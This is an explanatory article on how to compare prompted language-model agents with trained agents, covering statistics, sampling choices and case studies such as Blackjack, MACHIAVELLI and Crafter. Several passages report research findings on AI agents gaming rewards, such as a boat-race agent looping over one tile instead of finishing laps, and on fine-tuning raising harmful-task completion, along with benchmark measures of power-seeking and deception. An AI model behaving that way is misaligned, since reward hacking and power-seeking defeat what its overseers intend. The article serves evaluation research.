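# Comparing prompted language-model agents with trained agents: prompts, repeated runs and small samples

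## Prompted models, trained agents and what a score measures

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives the result and then acts again. The environment can be a card game, a web browser, a simulated robot or a computer's command line. For decades, researchers usually built good agents by training them on the task itself for thousands or millions of steps. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made another approach possible. Someone describes the task in ordinary text, and the model chooses the actions without further training. Researchers now often run both kinds of agent on the same tasks and report which scored higher. How useful this comparison is depends on how each score was produced.

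### An agent in its environment

Blackjack is a small example of the loop. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) ran agents on a standard simulated version of the game. At each step the agent gets an observation: the total of its own cards, the dealer's one visible card, and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It then chooses an action, either "hit" (draw a card) or "stick" (stop drawing). The environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss. An episode, here one complete game, ends when the agent sticks or goes over 21. For example, in a two-step episode, an agent holding 13 might hit, draw a 5, stick on 18, and receive +1 when the dealer finishes on 17.

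Other tasks run the loop for longer. At a command line, the observation is the text the computer printed, the action is the next command, and an episode can last hundreds of steps. Rewards also become scarcer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of how training transfers between domains, notes that many practical environments give a language-model agent only a success or failure signal at the end of an episode.

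An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In a neural network, the policy depends on the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, of which a large language model has billions. In *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort the methods for improving a language-model agent into those that change the weights and those that change only the text that goes into the model.

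### Prompts, harnesses and temperature

A prompted agent is a language model that acts in a task guided by instructions and examples. Its weights are not changed for that task, but its developer has already trained it on enormous amounts of text, and often on code and mathematics problems too.

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It cannot click a button, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. The software around the model, called the harness, adds these abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines the harness more exactly, as three procedures. The first builds the text that the model receives at each step, the second carries out the chosen action and records the result,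 and the third decides when to stop.

In the Blackjack experiment, the prompt given to OpenAI's GPT-4o opened with the goal of the game, the permitted actions and the meaning of the observations and rewards. The harness added the current hand, passed the model's reply to the game, and appended the new state, action and reward to the prompt. The model's average reward rose over 100 practice games although its weights did not change, an effect called in-context learning.

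A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects such an agent's choices. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random from these probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives "hit" 60% and "stick" 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 "hit" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. At temperature 2 it falls to 55%. An agent therefore behaves almost the same way in every run at a low temperature, while at a higher one two runs on the same task can differ from the first move.

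### Three kinds of trained agent

A trained agent has weights that were changed by training on the task or on closely related tasks. The term covers some very different kinds of agents.

The oldest kind is a small network trained from scratch. It starts with random weights, so it plays its first games at random, and it improves through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to the rewards its actions bring. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger used three algorithms of this kind as opponents for GPT-4o. One, the deep Q-network, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. Training moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next state, so the value of a win gradually spreads back to the decisions that led to it. The opponents trained for 100,000 episodes, and the resulting networks can only play Blackjack.

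Fine-tuning on demonstrations starts from a language model instead. The training data are step-by-step records of tasks done well, and training raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded action at each step. According to Du and colleagues, the records come from human experts, stronger language models, the model's own exploration or several agents working together. In the basic method, the records are fixed before training begins, so the model doesn't practice recovering from mistakes that aren't in them.

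Reinforcement learning can also train a language model. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more probable. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt counts as good or bad relative to the others in its group. Because the model produces the attempts, the training data change as the model changes. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of training as refining a pretrained model, in contrast to learning from scratch. The algorithm may be related to the one that trained the Blackjack network, but a pretrained model does not start with random play.

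Developers often combine these methods. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) started with an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, that solved 43.8% of 89 command-line tasks. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised this to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning on 15,000 other tasks then raised it to 64.0%. All three versions ran on prompts inside the same harness, because a language model still needs both after training.

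### A score is an estimate

Each of those percentages is an average over tasks and runs. Yang and colleagues gave their model three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, and Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger averaged the reward over 100 games. Different tasks, cards or random draws of tokens would have given a different number, so a score is only an estimate of the agent's underlying performance, which nobody observes directly.

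A benchmark score can estimate different quantities, depending on what the reader wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, offers a framework for distinguishing them. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader population of similar questions. Most leaderboard readers probably want generalized accuracy, because few people care about 89 particular command-line tasks for their own sake.

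An agent that solves 12 of 20 tasks, with one run at each, scores 60%. If the 20 tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. This is the typical distance between a score from 20 tasks and the agent's success rate on the whole pool. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 39% to 81%. The 95% means that if many studies each drew their own 20 tasks and computed an interval with a sound method, 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. With so few tasks, intervals from this simple formula contain it somewhat less often than that. Better formulas exist, but this one gives roughly the right width.

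A rival that solved 14 of the 20 tasks would look ten points better because of only two tasks. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 80 only halves the standard error, to about 5.5 points. For an average reward, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. GPT-4o averaged 0.20 per game of Blackjack over 100 games and the best trained network 0.04, with standard deviations of 0.94 and 0.96. Each average therefore has a standard error of nearly 0.1, so the gap of 0.16 is much weaker evidence of a real difference than it first looks.

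### The choices behind a score

This kind of interval accounts for chance variation across tasks and runs, but not for any of the many choices the researchers made before the first run.

| Side | Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | Model | Which model, in which version |
| | Prompt | Instructions, examples, the wording and layout of observations |
| | Harness | History, tools, retries, limits on steps and time |
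| | Temperature | How much chance goes into each action |
| | Tasks | Which tasks count toward the score, and how many runs each gets |
| Trained agent | Algorithm | How rewards or demonstrations change the weights |
| | Tuning | Settings such as the learning rate, and how many of them the researchers tried |
| | Training budget | How many episodes or steps of practice |
| | Training seed | The random starting point of the training run |
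| | Checkpoint | Which saved copy of the weights goes to the test |
| | Tasks | Which tasks serve for training and which for the score |

A network trained from scratch has no prompt, but a language model trained on the task needs a decision on every row. The choice on a single row can change the score considerably. Yang and colleagues measured scores of 55.1% to 57.3% between steps 20 and 60 of reinforcement learning, and the 64.0% comes from step 110, their highest-scoring checkpoint. For prompted models, Wang and colleagues ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes, and they conclude that a score belongs to a pair of model and harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) observes that many leaderboards hold either the model or the harness fixed, which leaves the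 interaction between the two unmeasured.

### Why people make the comparison

One reason is money. If a general model with a good prompt can do a job, nobody has to collect demonstrations or pay for training. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model they gave no robot training, to a simulated two-armed robot. It reached an average success rate of 51.6% on the benchmark RoboDojo, where the top entry on the public leaderboard, a trained system, had 32.3%. This is a weaker case against training robots than it looks, because the same model had scored only 22.5%, well below the best trained systems, in an earlier study with a different harness, a different prompt and less reasoning effort. The average also hides some tasks on which trained systems did much better. On a task that requires pressing buttons a given number of times, the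 best trained system succeeded in 96% of episodes and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Conversely, a small trained model can beat a large general one, which is attractive because small models are cheap to run, but the result can depend on the benchmark and the harness. In *RLPE* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts, beat two much larger general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two benchmarks but clearly lost to Claude Opus 5 on a third. The model of Yang and colleagues scored 64.0%, compared with 54.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the same harness. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, their model had been trained for that specific harness and GPT-5.4 had not. With OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 scores 77.3% on the public leaderboard.

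A wrong conclusion about safety could lead developers to choose the more dangerous kind of agent. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on harmless demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, while the share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from 23.8% to 61.9%. Part of the rise in harmful tasks may come from greater competence, since an agent that can finish more tasks can finish more harmful ones. Refusal rates are mixed evidence on this. On harmful web tasks, Llama refused far less often after fine-tuning, but the other two models refused slightly more often. On harmful coding tasks, all three refused less often.

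Prompted agents have safety failures too. Çağatan and Zhao put language models into small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, stepped back and forth over one tile to collect reward and never completed a lap. Reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, produced the same loop and opened a gap between reward and hidden score. The small models had scored near the floor before training, though, so they may have been too weak to exploit anything then. The prompt also contributed, because it deliberately left out the goal of the race. When Çağatan and Zhao told another prompted model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45.

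## Defining the claim and the groups compared

The Blackjack experiment compared one language model, GPT-4o using a single prompt, with networks trained by three algorithms. A headline could summarize the result as "language models beat trained agents", but that claim can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Target quantity | What the study must sample | What may stay fixed |
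|---|---|---|---|
| This prompt beats this checkpoint | Difference in expected score between one prompted agent and one saved set of weights | Tasks, and runs wherever chance affects an agent | Model, prompt, harness, checkpoint |
| This model at its best beats this method at its best | Difference in expected score after each side has searched for its best version within a stated budget | Fresh tasks for the final score, and ideally several complete searches | Model, training method, search budgets |
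| A typical user's prompt beats a typical training run | Difference between the average over users' prompts and the average over training seeds | Prompts from real users, training seeds, tasks, runs | Model, algorithm and its settings |
| Models as a class beat a class of methods | Difference between the averages over a defined population of models and a defined population of methods | Models from separate families, methods, and prompts and seeds within each | The rules for membership in each class |

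The four comparisons can give different results on the same data. For example, three prompts for one model might solve 70%, 55% and 40% of a large pool of tasks, while three training runs of one algorithm might solve 65%, 60% and 50%. A study that used the best prompt and the worst training run would find the prompted agent 20 points ahead. With the best prompt and the best training run, its lead would be 5 points. On average, though, the trained agents are ahead, 58% to 55%. If the study also included two weaker models that average 45% and 35%, and two weaker algorithms that average 30% and 25%, the language models would lead on average, 45% to 38%.

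A company choosing between two systems it already has only needs to compare its existing prompt with its existing checkpoint. A claim about the best each side can do needs a stated search budget, because the best of fifty prompts will usually score higher than the best of five. A claim about typical prompts needs prompts written by the people the claim is about, and ten prompts written by the researchers are only a sample of researchers' prompts.

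A claim about language models as a class is the hardest to support, because nobody has a complete list of models to draw from and a study can't sample the models that will come out next year. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that it usually suffices to test a hypothesis on several models and find one for which it holds. Such a result supports the much weaker claim that language models can beat trained agents.

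A leaderboard score reflects a model and its harness together, so most leaderboards don't provide enough evidence for even a claim about a single model. Separating their effects requires testing each model in several harnesses and several models in each harness, according to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026).

### Writing down the target quantity

Statisticians call the target quantity the estimand. *Measured or Real?* (2026) offers a compact way to write it. Each measurement belongs to a unit, such as a benchmark task, and to a replicate, which is one instance of the randomness that the study averages over:

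measured score of task *i* in replicate *s* = θ*ᵢ* + *eᵢₛ*

Here θ*ᵢ* is the average score on task *i* over the population of replicates, and *eᵢₛ* is the noise in replicate *s*. For a trained agent, a replicate can be a training seed. For a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, it can be a prompt configuration, meaning one wording of the instructions with one order of the answer options. Averaging θ*ᵢ* over the tasks for each agent and subtracting gives the difference between a typical prompt and a typical training run. If the claim is only about one particular prompt and one particular checkpoint, both stay fixed and the replicates are repeated runs.

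*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the stricter format of clinical trials to language-model agents. A trial must specify the population, the treatment, the outcome, how to handle events that disrupt the plan, and the summary measure. In a comparison of two agents, the population is a set of tasks and the treatment is the choice of agent. The outcome might be success or reward, disruptive events include server failures and exhausted token budgets, and the summary measure is usually a difference in averages. According to Zhang, researchers must also specify the unit of comparison, the number of runs, and whether the two agents share random seeds.

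Changing one part of the claim, such as how tasks are weighted, can change which agent scores higher. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software issues drawn in unequal numbers from 12 code repositories. One leading entry solved 79.2% of the issues and another solved 78.8%. When Huang gave each repository equal weight, the first scored 76.8% and the second 78.0%. The intervals around the reweighted scores overlap almost completely, so neither order is good evidence that one entry is better. Among the 45 possible pairs of the top ten entries, Huang found a stable winner in only 5, and in 39 the evidence was too weak to name one.

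The choice of outcome can also change the results. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts graded the attempts, but GPT-4o ranked first when a language model graded them. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, scores rose by 18 to 20 points when one success in four attempts was enough to pass.

### Who belongs to each side

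A cohort is the set of models, prompts, checkpoints or training runs that represents one side of the comparison, together with the rule used to select them. An inclusion rule is usable if another researcher could apply it and get the same list. "Every model that these three developers sold through an API on March 1" meets that test, but "a range of leading models" is too vague.

The rule should include the date because developers can change a model without changing its name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, whose performance on several benchmark tasks shifted substantially between March and June 2023. Lin recommends recording the exact model version, the settings and the date of every query, and keeping the raw outputs.

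An agent's success rate also depends on how researchers count runs that don't finish. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and times out in 20. Its success rate is 50% if time-outs count as failures and 62.5% if the researchers drop them. Dropping a run makes sense if the test server crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. Dropping a time-out is harder to justify, because the agent's slowness may have caused it.

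Such filters can remove a lot of data. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) re-examined SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of extra instructions. They started with 9,420 runs and kept 7,554. Of the dropped runs, 1,029 had no usable score and 760 had no matching run in the other condition. An earlier filter had already removed timed-out runs from part of the data.

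The comparison also needs a rule for invalid actions. A language model can reply with a paragraph of reasoning when the game requires a number. The harness can prompt the model again, count the turn as lost, or pick a random move, which pulls the agent's score toward that of a random player. A small network that only ranks legal moves can't choose an invalid one, so the rule affects only the language-model agent.

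Researchers need a rule for choosing which checkpoint of the trained agent to compare, because performance can rise and fall many times during reinforcement learning. They commonly report either the last policy or the best one among periodic evaluations. In experiments on simulated control tasks, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that common selection rules can choose a policy considerably worse than the best one produced during training. They recommend choosing the checkpoint by separate validation runs, within a limit on computation. Scores collected during training are a poor substitute because they tend to overestimate performance. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly recommends that training and evaluation environments ideally not overlap, and that researchers compare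 algorithms only on the evaluation environments.

Researchers have to settle all of this before anyone sees the results. Five rules with two defensible versions each give 32 possible analyses of the same runs. Someone who has seen the scores can justify the version that favors their preferred side, perhaps without noticing the bias. Language models make this easier because additional runs cost so little.

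Lin's remedy is preregistration, which means recording a plan before collecting data. Prompts need trial and error, so Lin suggests registering in two stages. Researchers first register how they will develop and check the prompts, then add the final protocol before the main experiment. They may depart from the plan if they explain why and also report the original analysis.

### A hundred runs of one model

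A researcher who asks one model the same question 1,000 times has 1,000 answers from only one model. Researchers who analyze those answers as if they came from 1,000 independent participants get intervals that are too narrow. In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Lin calls this common error pseudoreplication and gives almost exactly this example.

A formula shows how much too narrow. Take *M* independently chosen models with *R* runs each on the same task. The standard error of their average, as an estimate for the whole population of models, is

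√(σ²ₘₒdₑₗ / *M* + σ²ᵣᵤₙ / (*M* × *R*))

where σₘₒdₑₗ is the standard deviation of the models' true success rates and σᵣᵤₙ is that of single runs around their own model's rate. Suppose models differ by 10 points and each succeeds about half the time, which makes σᵣᵤₙ about 50 points. With one model and 100 runs, the standard error is √(100 + 25), or about 11 points. Ten thousand runs would only bring it down to 10. Ten models with ten runs each also take 100 runs in total, but the standard error falls to about 6.

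Treating the 100 runs of one model as 100 independent subjects would give a standard error of 5 points. That figure is correct only for a claim about this model with this prompt, not for one about language models in general. The same limit applies to trained agents, since 100 games played by one checkpoint all come from one training run.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent, which they generally aren't. Models from one family often share training data and code, and sometimes weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On average, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large set of benchmark results and 60% in another, at least about double the baseline. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them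 related to the other's text-only version, agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, so a cohort of only the best models may be less varied than it looks.

Using models from different developers helps, though maybe not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging *k* forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with each other reduces the error variance as much as averaging *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is in the usual range for human forecasters, would be equivalent to about 2.1. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting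 errors may also be more alike than errors in playing a game.

Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as a description of the models tested, without generalizing to others. The same advice probably applies to six versions of one model family.

### Choosing tasks by their results

The choice of tasks can decide a comparison even when nobody intends it to. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models on every set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 sets, six different models ranked first.

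The problem gets worse when researchers pick the tasks by looking at the scores they want to explain. An extreme score usually reflects both ability and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new runs. Zhang and Long demonstrated this with a rule that uses an agent's score without a skill to decide whether to load that skill. In the recorded runs, the rule appeared to improve results by 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" to remove any effect of the skills. The rule still appeared to gain 4 to 7 points, because the same lucky or unlucky runs had both guided the decision and counted toward the score. On runs not used for the decision, there was no statistically significant improvement.

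Fresh runs remove luck from the comparison, but they don't make the chosen tasks representative. If researchers keep only the tasks that one group of agents really is bad at, that group will look bad in every repetition.

Selecting questions by results doesn't always distort a ranking, however. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions by how difficult they were for a pool of models. Its developers checked the effect by selecting questions with six models and testing a seventh, then repeating this with different models left out. Scores fell by 8% to 16%, but the order of the left-out models stayed the same. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that keeping the questions one particular model fails, instead of selecting by difficulty for a whole pool, can put related models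 at an unfair disadvantage.

### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

MACHIAVELLI, a well-known benchmark from 2023, shows several of these problems together. Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced it in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* as a set of 134 text-based adventure games for studying whether agents behave unethically in pursuit of a goal. Labels on each scene record things such as deception, killing and power-seeking. The trained agent was a text-reading agent related to the deep Q-network, and the prompted agents included GPT-4.

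Pan and colleagues concluded that there is some tension between maximizing reward and behaving ethically. They also concluded that the reward-trained agent behaved worse than one that chose at random, while the language models improved on the random agent in both points and behavior.

The reported averages cover only 30 of the 134 games. According to the paper, reward-trained agents did poorly on the measures of behavior in these games, so higher scores went along with more harm. An engineer who later tried to reproduce the benchmark objected that the result on bad behavior is misleading because readers don't learn what happened in the other 104 games.

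The objection is sound. In a hypothetical case, trained agents are on average exactly as harmful as random ones, which score 100. The trained agents' scores vary from game to game in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Their 30 most harmful games out of 134 would still average about 127. A prompted agent whose behavior is unrelated to the trained agents' would average 100 on those same games, so it would look much safer only because of how the games were selected.

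There is a reasonable case for choosing games this way, because testing a method for making agents behave better requires games in which agents behave badly. The 30 games serve that purpose well, but they can't show how often reward training leads to harm.

The critic's other complaint was that only the trained agents had practice on the games used for testing. Pan and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps, or about 500 playthroughs at roughly 100 steps each, and kept the checkpoint with the highest training score. The language model also saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones, because the models of the time could not take in enough text.

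The gap may have been larger still. According to the critic's reading of the code, each training step advanced 16 copies of the game in parallel, so the total would be 800,000 steps and about 8,000 playthroughs. The figures of 50,000 and 800,000 steps could both be correct if the paper counted one step for all 16 copies. Pan and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained new agents with the original settings and also report 50,000 steps, but the number of copies can't be determined from that figure. The uncertainty affects estimates of how efficiently the network learned, but even 500 games is a great deal of practice compared with a language model that had never played.

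The new agents do help test whether the bad behavior was just luck in the original training runs. Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the 30 games, chosen mainly because they covered many types of harm. On a scale where the random agent scores 100, the new reward-trained agents scored 162 for ethical violations, 164 for seeking power and 177 for harm to other characters' well-being. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and training for reward does seem to produce worse behavior than random play in these games. The findings that reward conflicts with ethics and that the trained agent behaves worse than the random one still hold for some games, but they don't extend to all 134.

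Selection affects the conclusion about language models less directly, since the games were not picked for how language models behaved in them, and the random agent had no practice either. But the conclusion is weaker because it depends on which model is tested. Mujtaba and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to make their work easier to reproduce. Llama 2 earned 12.8% of the available points, against 12.0% for the random agent and 29.7% for the trained one, and it committed slightly more violations than the random agent. They conclude that their method behaves more ethically than "general-purpose LLM agents", but they tested only one old model with two prompts.

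Results for newer models are mixed. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a version of the benchmark for a widely used testing framework, includes results from June 2026 on all 30 games. The random agent again scores 100. Lower is better in every column except achievements, which are the goals an agent reaches in a game.

| Model | Achievements | Power | Harm to well-being | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
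| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 99.0 | 101.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.8 | 101.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |

None of the three models beats the random agent in every column. Haiku did less harm but also achieved less, while Sonnet achieved more and did slightly more harm to others' well-being. The scores for harm are all within ten points of the random agent's, and each model played each game only once, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

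The cohort also has limitations. The Claude models chose their actions through the framework's multiple-choice system, which differs from the original method. A run with a Claude Opus model stopped after 24 games because the money ran out. The prompts still contained no history, although current models can take in far more text than those of 2023. No newly trained agent competed, so the 2026 results can't show whether prompted agents have caught up with trained ones.

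## What each agent knows beforehand and how much it has practised

A network trained from scratch starts its first game of Blackjack with no information about the rules, including the rule that going over 21 loses. GPT-4o starts with whatever its training text contained about card games, and its prompt also explains the rules. But the network has played 100,000 practice games before the test, and GPT-4o only 100. In most comparisons of prompted and trained agents, the prompted agent likewise has more prior knowledge, from pretraining (the developer's original training on general data) and from its prompt, while the trained agent has had more practice in the environment.

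### What a study can hold equal

Researchers can try to make the comparison fairer by giving both sides the same amount of something. They could equalize at least five things, and each choice tends to favor one side.

| Quantity | What to report | Which side an equal amount favors |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Actions taken in practice and in the test | The prompted agent, because pretraining uses no steps |
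| Information about the rules | Instructions, manuals, examples, reward signals | The prompted agent, because a small network can't read a manual |
| Form of the observation | Pixels, numbers or text, and any program that converts them | The language model if it is text, usually the network if it is pixels or coded numbers |
| Computation | Operations in pretraining, training and play | The trained agent, unless the count covers only training for this task |
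| Money | Cost of training and cost per game | The prompted agent over a few games, the trained agent over many |

Both agents could be given the same number of environment steps. With 100 games of Blackjack each, the network would hardly have begun to learn, while with 100,000 the record of past games would no longer fit into GPT-4o's prompt. Anyone who picks a number in between is choosing how much the advantage from pretraining should count.

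Which agent costs less money depends on how many games it will play. Suppose training costs *F*, and each game then costs *c*ₜ with the trained agent and *c*ₚ with the prompted one. The prompted agent is cheaper overall for fewer than *F* / (*c*ₚ − *c*ₜ) games. If training costs $1,000 and a game costs 1 cent with the trained agent and $5 with the prompted one, the prompted agent is cheaper up to about 200 games.

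No way of matching the agents is neutral, because knowledge and practice have no common unit. The right match depends on what the study claims. The number of steps matters most to someone whose robot breaks when it fails, while money matters most to someone with a fast simulator. A study should report all five quantities, and preferably scores at several budgets. Comparing a language model with a fine-tuned version of itself avoids part of the problem, since both have the same pretraining.

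### GPT-4 and the Crafter paper

A well-known experiment from 2023 compared a prompted agent that had a manual with a trained agent that had a million steps of practice. Both played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, which Hafner designed for reinforcement learning (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The player has to find food and water, fight off monsters and build tools in a world that is new in every episode. There are 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point it loses and gains 0.1 for each one it regains.

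Crafter also has a separate score, calculated from the percentage of episodes *sᵢ* in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*:

score = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + *sᵢ*) ) − 1

The logarithm gives extra weight to rare achievements. Raising the success rate on diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum as raising the rate on wood from 90% to 95%. Two agents with the same reward can therefore have very different scores. An agent that unlocks the same 12 achievements in every game scores 11.4%, while one that averages 12 per game but unlocks each of the 22 equally often scores 54.5%.

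Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *SPRING*, had GPT-4 read the source text of Hafner's paper before playing. The model picked out the relevant paragraphs and summarized the objectives, actions and requirements. At each step, the harness prompted it with nine questions, such as which objects were nearby, which subtasks mattered most, and whether the requirements for each possible action were met. Each question came with the summary, the last two observations and the answers to the earlier questions it depended on. The answer to the last question determined the action.

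GPT-4 scored 27.3%, while the best trained agent, DreamerV3, scored 14.5%. DreamerV3 learns a model of how its environment behaves. Human experts score 50.5%. The rewards were much closer, at 12.3 ± 0.7 for GPT-4 and 11.7 ± 1.9 for DreamerV3. With only five trials of GPT-4, a difference of 0.6 is too small to show which agent earns more. The scores are better evidence that the agents differ, but mainly in how widely their achievements were spread.

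Wu and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time. The table ranks these versions by reward, together with the agents trained for a million steps.

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4, full system** | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| DreamerV3 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-4, with one crafting requirement deleted from the summary | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| DreamerV2, the previous version | 9.0 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4, with only the descriptions of actions | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
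| GPT-4, told to think step by step instead of answering the nine questions | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
| Rainbow, a relative of the deep Q-network | 5.0 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4, with the nine questions as a plain list | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
| PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm | 4.2 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5, full system | 3.3 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-4, asked only for the best action | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
| Random actions | 2.1 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4, without the summary | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

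GPT-4 beat every trained agent only when it had both the paper and the chain of questions. With the paper but without the chain, its reward was between 2.4 and 7.3, depending on the prompt. Only the prompt that asked just for the best action did about as badly as random play. Relying on the paper also made GPT-4 miss an easy achievement, according to Wu and colleagues. It never placed a stone, which random exploration often does, because the paper doesn't describe placing stones as useful.

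The observations differed too. Hafner's rules for Crafter allow agents only a small color image, from which they have to learn to read even their own inventory. The rules forbid using the game's internal map and inventory counts. GPT-4 couldn't take images, so Wu and colleagues wrote a program that compared the screen with the game's own pictures of trees, cows and tools. It produced sentences giving the distance and direction of the nearest object of each kind, plus the player's health and inventory. The program read only the screen, but it gave GPT-4 much of the information in the internal data. It left out more distant objects of each kind and switched off at night. None of the ablations measures how much this program helped, and nobody gave DreamerV3 the same text.

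Wu and colleagues point out that the trained agents also had help, because their reward covers every achievement in the game and designing such a reward takes expert knowledge. GPT-4 never used the reward to choose its actions. This is a fair point, but an agent receives the reward only after it has done something useful. GPT-4 had information from the paper in advance about which materials each tool needs.

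The scores also cover different stages of learning. Under Crafter's protocol, an agent's success rates cover all the episodes in its million steps of training, including the early ones, when it plays badly. The figures Wu and colleagues give for DreamerV2, PPO and the other older algorithms match Hafner's table exactly, so those scores are averages over training. The DreamerV3 score comes from a later paper and probably follows the same protocol. GPT-4 had no early training period to lower its average.

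The effect may be small for DreamerV3. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the ordinary game after a million training steps, and it scored 14.2%, almost the same as before. However, the test used only 20 games, which tends to lower the score because rare achievements may not turn up at all. This problem would be worse with five trials of GPT-4.

Giving both sides the same number of steps would have been impractical. Wu and colleagues estimate that each question cost about 6 cents, so the nine questions at each step cost 54 cents and a 500-step game cost up to $270. A million steps would have cost $540,000.

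### Leakage from pretraining

Leakage occurs when material from a test ends up in a model's training data. For a game, this could be the source code, a strategy guide or a record of solved levels. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers can usually only limit leakage or look for signs of it.

Wu and colleagues argue that Crafter was new to GPT-4 because the game came out after September 2021, which OpenAI gave as the end of the model's training data. The margin is very thin, because Hafner's paper on Crafter dates from the same month. The training data also certainly covered Minecraft, which shares Crafter's basic logic, and the dates can't rule out that this helped GPT-4.

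Some of the drop to a reward of 0.5 without the summary may have come from missing action names rather than from GPT-4 not knowing Crafter. The summary also contained the list of valid actions, and when GPT-4's answer named no valid action, the harness chose the default action, "Do". In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, a later version of GPT-4 earned 7.7 on ordinary Crafter without being given the rules. Its prompt did list the achievements, though, and names such as "collect wood" and "place table" are useful hints. The later model may also have seen Crafter during training.

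Test designers can also limit leakage by keeping tasks private, changing the rules of a known game, or leaving descriptions out of the prompt so that the model is less likely to recognize the environment. All of these methods have weaknesses. For instance, a private game can resemble public ones, and a model may recognize a famous puzzle from its layout alone.

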